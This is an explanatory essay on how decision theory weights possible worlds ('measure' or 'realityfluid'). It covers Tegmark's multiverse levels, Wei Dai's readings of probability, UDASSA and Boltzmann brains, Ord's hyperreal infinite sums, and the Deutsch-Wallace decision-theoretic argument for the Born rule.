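# Measure and realityfluid: how decision theory weighs agents in different possible worlds

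## What it means to give possible worlds a weight

In decision theory, a measure on possible worlds assigns each world a non-negative number, so that someone can add up the good and bad results of an act across all of them. A "world" here is a complete way things could go, whether or not they do go that way. The larger a world's number, the more its contents count. People already use such weights when they think about risk. A homeowner, for example, weights the world in which the house burns down by the chance of a fire. The weights become puzzling when we treat many worlds as real at once, or keep counting a world after everyone knows that it did not come about.

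Different groups of writers have different names for these weights. Some physicists who think that quantum events split the world call a branch's weight its "measure of existence". Philosophers who take the weight to express concern call it a "caring measure". On LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of the debate, it is usually called "reality fluid" or "realityfluid", which means measure understood as how real a world is. The weight helps determine how much the preferences of an agent in one world count against those of an agent in another. This matters, for instance, in acausal trade, where two agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of the other.

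### The kinds of world

The physicist Max Tegmark sorts proposed parallel universes into four levels, and most of this literature uses his numbering. Level I, as he describes it in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), is more of our own space. If space is infinite and matter in it takes up every possible starting arrangement, then the local arrangement recurs, and he puts the nearest identical copy of any reader about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. Whole Hubble volumes, regions the size of the observable universe, start to repeat after about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁸ metres. Level II contains regions that inflated by different amounts in the early universe and can have different physical constants.

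Level III consists of quantum branches. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, the quantum state divides during a measurement into nearly independent histories, called branches, and every possible result occurs in some of them. Level IV contains every mathematical structure, including those with different fundamental equations. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark bases Level IV on two assumptions: that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure, and that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. He regards Level I as fairly uncontroversial and the higher levels as increasingly speculative. Rejecting either assumption defeats this argument for Level IV but does not affect any support that cosmology and quantum mechanics give the other levels.

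Counterfactual outcomes are another kind of world, and Tegmark's scheme doesn't include them as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, discusses them in *Mixed Reference* (2012), using the Kennedy assassination as an example. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" may well be true. Yet no arrangement of particles in this universe matches what it describes, and Yudkowsky holds that no counterfactual universe exists for it to match either. We work out whether it is true by taking a causal model of what did happen, setting the part about Oswald to a different value by hand, and recomputing everything downstream. On this account, a counterfactual world is the output of a calculation. It can still carry a weight, because the agent gave it some probability before learning the facts, and an agent following updateless decision theory keeps choosing by those original weights.

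If there are infinitely many worlds, giving each the same weight and counting them has no settled answer, because the proportions depend on the order of counting. Half of the positive integers are even when they are listed in their usual order, but two thirds are even when they are listed as 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, although each integer still appears exactly once. Observers in disconnected universes lack even the customary order that integers have, so Tegmark concludes in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) that one must sample the universes with statistical weights. He calls the problem of finding those weights mild and treatable at Level I, severe at Level II and "horrendous" at Level IV. Some cosmologists have proposed weights in proportion to volume at Level II. The usual suggestion at Level IV is to give simpler structures more weight, and a proposal called UDASSA applies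 that idea to the experiences of individual observers.

### A sum of measure times utility

Standard decision theory scores an act by its expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each (a number for how good it is by her own lights) by its probability given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Now describe the worlds finely enough that the act and the world together settle the outcome. If the act does not itself alter the weights, the sum becomes

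V(a) = Σ m(w) × U(a, w)

where m(w) is the measure of world w. The arithmetic is the same as before. But the second formula is silent on what m is: it requires only that no weight be negative and, by convention, that the weights add up to 1. Even the convention does little work, since doubling every weight doubles every act's score and leaves their ranking alone.

A quantum coin shows how much room this leaves. An experimenter prepares a qubit, the simplest quantum system with two outcomes, rotates it by a chosen angle and measures it. Suppose the rotation leaves an amplitude of about 0.894 on heads and 0.447 on tails. An amplitude is the number that quantum mechanics attaches to an outcome, and its square gives the outcome's probability by the Born rule, so heads gets 0.8 and tails 0.2. Somebody offers the agent a bet that is worth 10 units of utility on heads and costs her 30 on tails:

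0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

Declining scores 0, so she should accept.

This sum can represent uncertainty. Only one result will happen, and she is four times as confident of heads as of tails. It can also represent how she divides her concern. In that case both results will happen, leaving one successor of hers 10 better off and another 30 worse off, and she gives the winner four fifths of her concern. The sum is 2 either way. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) presents these as the two main proposals for what should play the part of probability when every outcome happens, and finds the second more promising. The second comes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who argued in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that an agent who believes in branching cannot be genuinely uncertain about the outcome. Such an agent should instead care about all her future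 branches, and the "probabilities" are how much she cares about each.

The physicist Lev Vaidman gives ignorance a larger role. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022), he notes that the weight can be read as the probability of being in a particular branch, which makes sense for someone whose world has already split but who has not yet looked at the result. He adds that a classical world has a measure of either zero or one, whereas a quantum world can have a measure in between. In *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, he proposes that if a world of measure μ splits, the probability of ending up in a successor of measure μᵢ is μᵢ/μ. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how much measure her own branch started with. If it started with 0.01 and her successors get 0.008 and 0.002, the odds are still four to one.

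The two understandings do differ for an agent whose preferences are about the whole collection of worlds. Suppose she wants only that somebody, somewhere, sees tails. She has a 0.2 chance of getting her wish if only one result occurs, but is certain to get it if both do. The formula above doesn't show this difference because it assigns utility to each world separately and then adds.

Counting the branches instead of weighting them would reverse her decision, because there are two kinds of result, heads and tails, and the plain average of 10 and −30 is −10. *PSA*, a LessWrong post about the measure problem, proposes doing without a measure and adding up everything one cares about across all possible realities. It draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's work on hyperreal numbers, a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. A commenter raised the same problem, noting that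 a biased quantum coin produces two worlds with unequal probabilities. The post's author answered that inside a quantum universe one would integrate over the usual quantum measure, and that the proposal concerned only the sum over universes. But the post concedes that this sum depends on the order of its terms, and the author speculates that the only principled order may come from a ranking by simplicity. If so, choosing an order has much the same effect as choosing weights.

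Another reason choices alone may not reveal the weights is that any factor taken out of a world's measure can be put into its utility. If both branches have a weight of 0.5, raising the value of the win from 10 to 16 and shrinking the loss from 30 to 12 gives the same total as before, 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 12 = 2. Decision theorists normally rule this out by assuming that a prize is worth the same in whichever world the agent wins it. That assumption is natural when only one world is real, but less obviously so when an agent is free to care more about some real worlds than about others.

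### Four readings of the weight

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory, treats probabilities as weights on entire world-histories in a short LessWrong post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He considers four answers to what those weights could mean. He had held each one at some point, and he has complaints about all of them.

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also have to be very lucky to be here. And since nobody knows anything about the process that selects the real world, nobody has grounds for choosing one set of weights over another.
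- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in. Before making any observation, I have no reason to think myself likelier to be in one than in another. Yet the weights cannot all be equal. (In an endless list of worlds, equal positive weights add up to infinity and equal zero weights add up to zero, so neither can add up to 1.)
- Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights say how real each one is. Dai notes that people call this the "measure" or "reality fluid" view. He finds it arbitrary which worlds get more reality, and again sees no information from which to work out the amounts.
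- All possible worlds are real, and the weights say how much I care about each. This too looks arbitrary, but Dai thinks that may be less of a problem, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He adds a less comfortable way of putting it: the move drops one more hard problem onto the pile labelled "values", where it may never get solved.

The common problem, according to Dai, is that weights assigned before any observation should express total ignorance, and no definite set of weights does. He tries the universal distribution, which treats the world's history as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) fed with random input. But the result depends on which machine one chooses, and that choice is itself information with no source. He also considers whether evolution might have built sensible starting weights into human genes. We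 could trust those only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating, and evolution would then need starting weights of its own. Dai leans towards the caring view because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. He also likes its fit with updateless decision theory, which he thinks ordinary updating on evidence approximates well enough to work in most situations.

His objection to degrees of reality seems much weaker for quantum branches than for Level IV. Physics gives each branch a number, the squared amplitude, and experimenters see results at the frequencies it predicts. That number isn't made up, though one can still ask why it should guide anyone's choices. Level IV has no theory above the mathematical structures that determines how much of each there is, so the objection that the weights are arbitrary applies in full. The caring view offers more comfort to people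 who mind an arbitrary preference less than an arbitrary fact, and Dai does not argue that everyone should.

### Where the name "realityfluid" comes from

Dai's remark shows that people were already using the term "reality fluid" in 2009. Earlier that year, in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky had called the same quantity by plainer names, "measure" and "amount of experience". He wrote that when someone tosses a fair quantum coin, half of their measure goes into each branch, and that what they should expect to see follows the quantum measure "for unknown reasons".

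By December 2012 Yudkowsky had added the word "magical" to "reality fluid". *Mixed Reference* defends the thesis that every meaningful statement comes down to two ingredients, physical fact and logic. The Born rule looks like an exception, since it seems to describe how real different parts of the quantum state are. Yudkowsky asks whether this could be a basic law, and observes that such a law could just as easily have used the amplitude's size to the power 1.99999 instead of its square. Accepting it would mean adding a third ingredient, which he calls "fundamental-degree-of-realness a.k.a. magical-reality-fluid". He does not think we can simply discard the notion, because if talk of degrees of realness is nonsense, he says, we cannot state that copies of ourselves living under orderly physical laws are more common than Boltzmann brains, minds assembled by random fluctuation, memories included.

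Yudkowsky explained the odd name the following year, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He uses it for an area of philosophy where he feels "quite confused", and he chose "blatantly wrong terminology" on purpose, so that he would not mistake his reasoning about the confusion for a solution to it. Later writers often drop the "magical", and his warning with it, and use "reality fluid" as an ordinary label for any objective weight, as *PSA* does.

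The academic counterpart of realityfluid is Vaidman's measure of existence, which does little more to explain why the weight exists. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports his position that the many-worlds interpretation needs at least one added mathematical postulate about the relative size of worlds, and the measure of existence is that postulate. The paper uses it to build a rule of indifference between branches that take up the same amount of reality, which ties a physical quantity directly to rational belief.

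### Measure, headcount and bargaining weight

People often conflate three quantities when they argue about other worlds: the measure of a world, the number of people in it, and an agent's bargaining weight. Bargaining weight is how much an agent's utility counts in a plan that several agents carry out together.

Measure and headcount can vary independently. After the quantum coin toss, the heads and tails branches may hold the same number of people, even though heads has four times as much measure. In some imaginable cases, however, the weights do reduce to a count. *One World versus Many* (2009) describes a multiverse whose branches are simulations that advanced beings run. The inhabitants, who don't know this, see zeroes about three quarters of the time, infer branch weights close to 3/4 and 1/4, and treat those weights as a measure of importance. The importance they assign to the branches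 corresponds to the number of simulations.

How to account for the number of people in each world is a separate decision, and it can change which action scores higher. Suppose world A has measure 0.8 and 10 inhabitants, world B has measure 0.2 and 1,000 inhabitants, and an agent can give one unit of welfare to everyone in A or to everyone in B. If each person counts at their world's full measure, helping A scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and helping B scores 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the inhabitants share their world's measure equally, each person in A counts for 0.08 and each person in B for 0.0002, so helping A scores 0.8 and helping B scores only 0.2.

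Yudkowsky tries out the sharing rule in *Pascal's Muggle*. Each universe in a Level IV multiverse receives 2^(-L) of the reality fluid, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. That fluid is divided equally among the universe's causal elements, so if there are N of them, each gets 1/N of it. He offers this as a best guess, and says that part of its appeal is that the sum over everything real can then be finite. This is a reason to want the rule to be true, but only weak evidence for it.

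Bargaining weight enters the calculation at a different point from measure. Two agents with a joint plan might choose whatever maximizes b₁U₁ + b₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities and b₁ and b₂ are their bargaining weights. U₁ and U₂ already take measure into account, because it determines how much each agent values what happens in each world. The bargaining weights depend on the terms the two would accept, and so partly on how well each could do without a deal. An agent in a branch of tiny measure might still get good terms if the other side badly wants something that only she can provide. Setting b₁ and b₂ equal to the measures of the two agents' worlds is a further assumption that needs its own argument.

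## Weighting worlds by simplicity as a fact about reality

If measure is a fact about worlds, as the word "realityfluid" suggests, and not something anyone chooses, then something has to determine how much each world gets. The usual candidate is simplicity, with a world that a short program can generate getting more measure than one that needs a long program. Dai's complaint that nobody has any information for working out such weights still applies, but the view solves some problems that are hard to solve any other way.

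An unweighted multiverse can make evidence useless. Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, takes this problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose physicists measure a constant of nature and get the value T1. If reality is big enough, somebody observes T1 whatever the true laws are, even if only a Boltzmann brain that seems to remember running the experiment. The probability that someone makes this observation is then 1 on every theory, so the observation favours none of them. Tomasik tries giving equal credence to every observer one might be. With this approach, a physicist can infer which part of a given multiverse she probably occupies, but not which of two huge multiverses exists.

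Weights that favour simplicity also reproduce ordinary induction. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, compares, as of 31 May 2026, the hypothesis that the sun rises every day with the hypothesis that it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Both fit everything anyone has seen. But a program that generates the second world needs an extra clause about the date, and if that clause takes 20 bits, the second world starts with about a millionth of the first world's weight. The general method, called Solomonoff induction after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives shorter programs more weight, discards those whose output conflicts with the observations so far, and predicts with the rest.

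If worlds with shorter programs really have more measure, Occam's razor needs no further defence, because most of what exists is simple and people who expect simplicity are mostly right. This seems the best reason to want the weights to be a fact. Someone who treats simplicity as a preference can say only that she cares most about the worlds where her inductions succeed.

### From programs to observers

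UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", turns this idea into a weight for each observer-moment. According to the *UDASSA* page on Issa Rice's wiki, Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. The researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. By then, Dai had given it up for updateless decision theory.

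The programmer Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, applies the universal distribution to patterns of every kind, observers included. If coin flips supply the universal Turing machine's input, the chance that they spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). The measure of a pattern x is the total for all the programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x

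Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest programs matter most. But there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of each length would together contribute 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The standard remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, whose own bits show where they end. No such program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1.

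The self-selection assumption connects these numbers to experience. Finney's version is "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admits that this sounds as if you might have been a table or the number 3. He responds by comparing only objects that resemble us in nature and complexity, which is sensible enough, but he doesn't derive this restriction from the theory.

Finney (2005) shows in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure* that an observer can't simply inherit the full weight of her universe. A program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on forever is one of the shortest there are, so weighting by simplicity gives it a high weight. For any observer-moment, it eventually prints a number that encodes it. If every observer-moment inherited the program's full weight, we should all conclude that we are numbers in its output.

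Dai's solution was to count the bits needed to find the observer as well as those needed to generate the world. The first part of a program for an observer-moment uses n bits to generate a universe from its laws and starting conditions, and the second uses m bits to locate the observer in it and read off her experience. Together they give a weight of 2^(−(n+m)). In the counting universe, the second part has to specify the whole experience, which Finney guesses would take gigabytes, so that universe contributes practically nothing. In a universe like ours, he estimates that picking out a brain-sized piece of space takes about 300 bits, which is plausible because 300 bits can label about 2 × 10⁹⁰ places. He puts the whole second part at under 1,000 bits.

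To compare the weights of two people in the same universe, suppose the laws take 500 bits to specify, the pointer to Ann takes 290 and the pointer to Ben takes 300.

- Ann's weight is 2^(−790).
- Ben's weight is 2^(−800).

Ann's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times Ben's. The length of the laws cancels out because Ann and Ben are in the same universe. It matters only when we compare observers in different universes. An observer whose laws are 10 bits longer than Ben's and whose pointer is 10 bits shorter has the same weight as Ben.

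Pointers also keep the total weight finite in an infinite universe, even if it has infinitely many observers who each have some weight. Christiano used pointers mainly for this purpose. A pointer to someone who lives 10⁴⁰ time steps after a natural starting point needs about 133 bits just to state the number of steps, and pointers to later observers need more.

Finney had more trouble with quantum randomness. On the many-worlds interpretation, a pointer has to record which way every earlier split went, which makes it enormously long. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney considered rejecting many worlds for this reason, but he saw that the alternative was odd too. For the program to stay short, apparent quantum chance would have to come from a pseudorandom generator with a small seed, and all of human history would follow from that seed.

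A later formulation avoids this by giving weight to simple probability distributions as well as to simple outputs. If a history contains k random bits, there are 2ᵏ possible histories, each with a share of 2^(−k), and those shares add up to 1. Any one branch gets very little weight, but branches with random-looking histories together get a lot, so being in one is not surprising. The formulation still needs a distribution over branches, which physics supplies as the squared amplitude.

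### Boltzmann brains and other predictions

UDASSA's best-known success concerns Boltzmann brains. After the stars burn out, the universe may become a thin, disordered gas of particles. If the gas lasts forever, it will produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains, while there will be only finitely many ordinary ones. Anyone who counts all these brains equally should then conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain.

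In a follow-up post, Matolcsi calculates how pointers affect this argument. Suppose all the pointers of length n share 1/n² of a universe's measure. Then all the pointers of N bits or more share about 1/N. The number of random arrangements the soup must go through before it produces a brain grows exponentially with the number of atoms in the brain, so a pointer to the successful arrangement needs about as many bits as the brain has atoms. A human brain has around 10²⁶ atoms, so by this calculation all the Boltzmann brains that ever form together hold about 10⁻²⁶ of the universe's measure.

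A reader then found a much shorter pointer, which describes the ordinary person and adds an instruction to find the first exact match in the soup. The instruction might take only 20 bits, which would give the Boltzmann copy about a millionth of the original's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thinks the paradox is still mostly resolved, because a millionth is small and one can do almost nothing for a Boltzmann brain anyway. Nearly all Boltzmann brains would also experience noise, so an orderly experience is strong evidence against being one. But the reader pointed out that on some universal machines the extra instruction would be built in and add no length, so how reassuring the result is depends on which machine one starts from.

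Finney lists further predictions. The laws of physics and the initial conditions should each fit into a short program. There should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive now. If people ever run human minds on very small or very fast hardware, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds, unless there are a great many of them.

Physics has so far fit the first prediction, though many people who have never heard of UDASSA also expect simple laws. Finney's prediction that the universe should be not much bigger than human beings require seems harder to reconcile with astronomy. With a hundred billion galaxies, the pointer needs about 37 more bits than it would with one. A defender would have to argue that no comparably short set of laws gives a smaller universe with people in it, and nobody knows whether that is true.

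### People who are easier to find

If measure is how much of an experience there is, Ann's welfare counts for 1,024 times as much as Ben's. An agent who weights by measure should then spare Ann an hour of pain rather than spare a thousand people in Ben's position the same hour, because her relief counts for 1,024 and theirs for 1,000 in total. Ann's greater measure may have nothing to do with what her experience is like. It could come from living beside a conspicuous landmark, or at a moment whose date has a short description.

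Finney tentatively accepts that larger and slower minds have more measure because they are easier to find in space and time. He concludes that people who upload themselves to tiny, fast computers might lose so much measure that it would be like "taking a large chance of dying". Others might see this conclusion as a reason to doubt the measure.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long critique of UDASSA in 2021, calls this feature "soul magnetism". In his example, God creates a million identical men, all named Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Each knows he is one of the Joes but not which one. If the shortest program finds a Joe by the binary number on his door, it needs one digit for Joe 1 and four (1010) for Joe 10. On the machine Carlsmith uses, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so Joe 1 has 27 times the weight of Joe 10, as if low-numbered Joes attracted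 souls.

He tests the idea with a bet. You wake once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Room 2's number is one digit longer, so you should be 75% confident of being in Room 1. Somebody offers you $30 if you are in Room 1, in exchange for $70 if you are in Room 2:

0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = 5

You accept at both wakings because you reason identically at each, and you lose a total of $40 every time. Carlsmith doesn't really expect to walk out of Room 1 three times out of four.

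A defender can reply that door numbers oversimplify, and that the true shortest pointer would use something else and might treat people almost equally in ordinary cases. Carlsmith sees little reason to expect this, since a single extra digit already lowers a person's weight so much. Nearly equal weights would also undermine one of UDASSA's attractions, which is that it limits how far people should favour a cosmological theory merely because the theory contains more observers like them. That limit depends on the later observers having very little weight.

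The defender's better reply starts from Carlsmith's concession that equal weights cannot add up to 1 if there are infinitely many Joes, so anyone who wants ordinary probabilities has to treat some Joes as likelier than others. This is a good argument for unequal weights, but it gives no reason to base them on the length of a Joe's address.

Carlsmith's other objection may be more serious in practice. To use UDASSA, one has to know which pointer is shortest, and nobody does. He imagines ten people in rooms that God has marked with prime numbers, progressively larger hats, and pigeons singing Britney Spears songs. Under rival theories of how to reason about one's own location, it is easy to work out how likely you are to be the third person from the right. Under UDASSA, the probability depends on whether primes, hats or pigeons give the most compact address. Even the division into laws and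 pointer is a guess, as Finney more or less admits when he says he "strongly" suspects that such programs contribute most of our measure. The shortest program for someone's experience might use the same bits to specify the laws and to locate the person, or might not simulate a world at all.

### Which machine, and why a computer?

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a program of some fixed length k that makes A imitate B. So whatever B prints from n bits, A can print from n + k bits, and A's weight for it is at least 2^(−k) times B's. This is why Finney describes the distribution as "dominant", and why people call it universal. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page similarly says that a rival rule for deciding which observer one is can have only a limited advantage, and that the limit depends on how complicated the rival rule is.

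The constant k can be large, however. Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. That estimate is absurd on most machines, but reasonable on some contorted machine with Bigfoot built into its programming language. The usual defence is that predictions from different machines converge as evidence accumulates. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide now, with the evidence he has, whether to go next door.

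Finney defends this view but acknowledges that computability theory does not single out a best machine. If one machine makes heads more likely and another makes tails more likely, they can't both be right about a coin. He hopes that someone will one day find an obvious "unit" machine of which all the others are variants, but he calls this "relatively unlikely".

Convergence helps even less when the weights determine how much each person's welfare counts. In prediction, evidence eventually outweighs the constant, but if one machine gives Ann the shorter pointer and another gives it to Ben, no further observation of either will show which of them has more measure. A realist about measure therefore has to believe there is a right answer that nobody can discover.

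The assumption that every world is computable causes a different problem. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling a box that solves the halting problem. The box reports whether any given program would ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Earth's scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of, and it never fails. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud reasons by UDASSA. It assigns such boxes a probability of exactly zero, so it attributes the test results to chance and forbids the sale. Dai thinks people would, and should, eventually believe that the box works.

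Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, forwarded a colleague's suggestion that the AI could believe in a box that works for all programs up to some size S. Dai calculated that the AI would give this hypothesis a probability of around 2^(−S), because the answers up to size S contain about S bits of information that no program can compress. However large the tested size is, the AI would give only a 2^(−100) probability to the box working for programs 100 bits longer. A person who had watched the box succeed a million times would be far more confident.

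Moving to a more powerful kind of computer doesn't help, because there is always a still more powerful kind that gets probability zero. Dai had tried measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory, and found that this also gave probability zero to some devices that seem very unlikely but not impossible.

Finney accepts the verdict. He argues that if the universal distribution is right, the aliens are cheating, and imagining otherwise is like imagining a formula that is both true and false. He grants that an ideal reasoner might need to be ready to revise any belief, but he expects the case for or against the distribution to come more from mathematics and logic than from observation. This position is consistent, but it makes the realist more certain that the world is computable than any experiment could make her of anything else. That is strange for a theory whose main appeal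 is that it explains learning from experience.

### Obelisks and worlds on paper

Agents can change how easy they are to describe, and Matolcsi's follow-up post draws two uncomfortable conclusions from this. Suppose there are a trillion civilizations, so picking one out by its position takes about 40 bits. One of them builds the largest golden obelisk. If the description "the civilization with the largest golden obelisk" takes only 25 bits, that civilization's measure rises by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A party it then holds around the obelisk would matter far more than it otherwise would.

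Every other civilization has the same incentive. Matolcsi thinks the race might do some good at first, because it would shift measure from lifeless rock to places with people in them. After that, the civilizations would mostly be taking measure from each other, and they would keep building until they ran out of resources. They could agree to limit the race, but he expects that some would refuse and that a good share of resources would be wasted anyway. He means the obelisk as a joke, and thinks a real race would more likely involve enormous computations that are simple to describe, such as finding very late digits of π.

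In his other case, physicists discover that our universe has very simple laws, and therefore a lot of measure, but that it will run out of usable energy. Mathematicians design a program for a better world with unlimited time and resources, and people add uploads of their own brains to it. The uploads make the program so long that the better world has almost no measure. People can't run the program in our universe either, because it never ends. So they print it and cover whole galaxies with copies. The better world now has a short specification: run our universe, find the most common text in it, and run that text as a program. Because this specification is short, the better world now has substantial measure.

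When a reader proposed switching to the speed prior, a rule devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that also penalizes long running times, Matolcsi doubted that it would help. As he understands it, the rule adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so aliens who lived when the universe was half its present age would have only a one-bit advantage over us, which a slightly bigger obelisk would offset. The reader countered that finding the largest obelisk might require running the universe very far into its future. Matolcsi replied that pointing to an ordinary human on Earth already takes a lot of computation. He thought a penalty severe enough to stop the race might also favour the hypothesis that the world began yesterday.

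A committed realist could accept both cases, since a world where monuments make their builders more real involves no contradiction. But measure was supposed to be a background fact that determines how much agents' actions matter, and in these cases agents can increase it themselves. An agent who maximizes measure times utility would have good reason to put increasing measure ahead of improving anyone's life.

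Some people take the middle position that reality fluid exists and that the universal distribution is the best available guess at how it is distributed. This makes it easier to reject the obelisk race, since the guess may be wrong in exactly those cases. Matolcsi objects that nothing could correct the guess. If the far side of his room had very little reality fluid, he would notice nothing when he walked over to it. Someone who regards simplicity as her own preference sets the weights herself, so she can rule out obelisks and posters by stipulation, which a realist can't do.

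Dai had earlier questioned whether one's own measure should guide choices at all. In 2007, in a discussion of Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney suggested that even someone who thinks she is probably in the larger of two groups might ignore that probability when she acts. She would instead go by the measure of the outcomes she cares about, an idea Finney credited to Dai.

### Adding everything up instead

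The measureless proposal in *PSA* is meant to avoid all this. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, supplies the mathematics behind it. Ordinary arithmetic gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … the same total, infinity, although every term in the second sum is larger. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers to tell such sums apart. A hyperreal number stands for an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and for an infinite sum Ord uses the sequence of its running totals:

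- 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord writes this number as ω.
- 2 + 2 + 2 + … has running totals 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω.
- 0 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 0, 1, 2, …, which is ω − 1.

If each term is the welfare of one generation, the third future is worse than the first by exactly one unit, so making one generation worse off still matters in an infinite world. The method also handles a standard puzzle about infinite populations, which compares a universe where 99% of the people on every planet are happy with one where 99% are miserable. All the people in the two universes can be paired off, so the universes are equal by a simple count. Under Ord's method, the happier universe is better by an infinite amount.

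Comparing two hyperreals requires a rule for which sets of positions in a sequence count as "large". Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set of positions. Mathematicians call such a rule a free ultrafilter, and nobody can write a complete one down. The choice of ultrafilter doesn't affect the sums above, but it can matter when the running totals swing back and forth.

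In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied describes how Ord's paper persuaded him that infinity plus one should be larger than infinity. He then wrote *PSA*, which goes well beyond Ord's paper. Ord sums over times, which are ordered, and over regions of space, for which he has to pick a starting point. Ord says he can't see how to apply the method to an infinite set of persons with no structure. A collection of all possible worlds looks much more like that set than like a series of generations.

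The biased quantum coin remains a problem for the measureless approach. Schmied would use the quantum measure inside a universe, which avoids a weight at one level by introducing one at another. The commenter who had raised the coin pointed out that UDASSA needs only one level, because the universal distribution gives the coin's odds after enough observations, without anyone first separating universes from their contents. Schmied then clarified that he too would sum over all the computations that lead to one's observations. He said that getting the right odds from this sum depends on whether some preference for simplicity emerges from it. Until someone shows that it does, the measureless approach has no explanation of its own for why a coin comes up heads 80% of the time.

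Schmied is less troubled by the order of summation. In Ord's theory, rearranging infinitely many terms can change a total, though rearranging finitely many never does. Ord cites a proof that no theory can both rank a future as better whenever some generation gains and none loses, and ignore every infinite rearrangement. Schmied accepts this as a consequence of giving up the idea that two collections are the same size whenever their members can be paired off.

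A reader of his post showed how high the price can be. Compare these two streams of welfare:

- 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …
- −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …

The running totals of the first stream are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, and those of the second are −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0. If the even positions form a large set, both streams are worth exactly 0. Adding a single 0 to the front of each stream moves the zeros in the running totals to the odd positions, so the first stream becomes worth ω/2 and the second −ω/2. One neutral day has turned a tie into an infinite difference. If the odd positions are the large set instead, the streams differ infinitely at first and the extra day makes them tie.

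One can at least say that time orders generations, but possible worlds have no such sequence. Schmied concedes that if simplicity has to order them, some of the problems with simplicity might return.

He also grants that his approach, unlike UDASSA, doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains. Suppose a universe has N ordinary observers, followed by one Boltzmann brain in every later period, without end. The sum then contains about ω Boltzmann brains, so the ordinary share is roughly N/ω, which is smaller than any positive fraction. Schmied thinks the problem is less bad than it looks and has promised a post about it. A commenter has suggested that it may be connected to the problem of order. Reordering the observers within this one universe doesn't help, because N is finite and there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains. But infinitely many such universes contain infinitely many observers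 of both kinds, and either kind can make up nearly all of the running total, depending on the order of counting.

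## Weighting quantum branches by squared amplitude

On the many-worlds interpretation, each quantum branch has a physical weight, its squared amplitude, so nobody has to choose a programming language or an order of counting to get one. But physics gives no reason for that weight to guide anyone's choices. Suppose a quantum coin gives heads a weight of 2/3 and tails a weight of 1/3. If both results happen, the person who sees tails is as real as the person who sees heads, and it isn't obvious why she should count for half as much.

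David Wallace's *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002) divides the problem of probability in two. The incoherence problem is how talk of chance can make sense when every outcome occurs. The quantitative problem is why the chances, if there are any, should equal the squared amplitudes rather than, say, being the same for every branch. Wallace builds on the physicist David Deutsch's 1999 proposal to start from choices. Someone who knows she is about to branch can still place bets that leave some of her successors richer than others. Deutsch and Wallace argue that if she is rational, she must weigh her successors' interests by squared amplitude.

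### From equal branches to unequal ones

Take first a coin with equal amplitudes on heads and tails. The agent can bet on either side for the same prize, and she cares about the prize but not about the coin. In a passage that the philosopher Huw Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, quotes at length, Wallace adds a device that erases every trace of the result once the winner has the prize. The argument then runs as follows:

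1. A bet on heads, followed by erasure, leaves a branch of weight 1/2 with the prize and a branch of weight 1/2 without it.
2. A bet on tails, followed by erasure, leaves exactly the same two branches.
3. The two procedures differ only during the fraction of a second before the erasure, which doesn't interest her, so she should value them equally.
4. She doesn't mind the erasure either, so she should value the two plain bets equally.

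She therefore gives each side half of her concern. This argument would fail in a single world, because only one side would come up, and anyone who knew which would bet on it whatever the weights were. When both sides come up, no such fact favors one over the other. The same reasoning applies to any number of branches with equal amplitudes, so each of three such branches gets a third of her concern.

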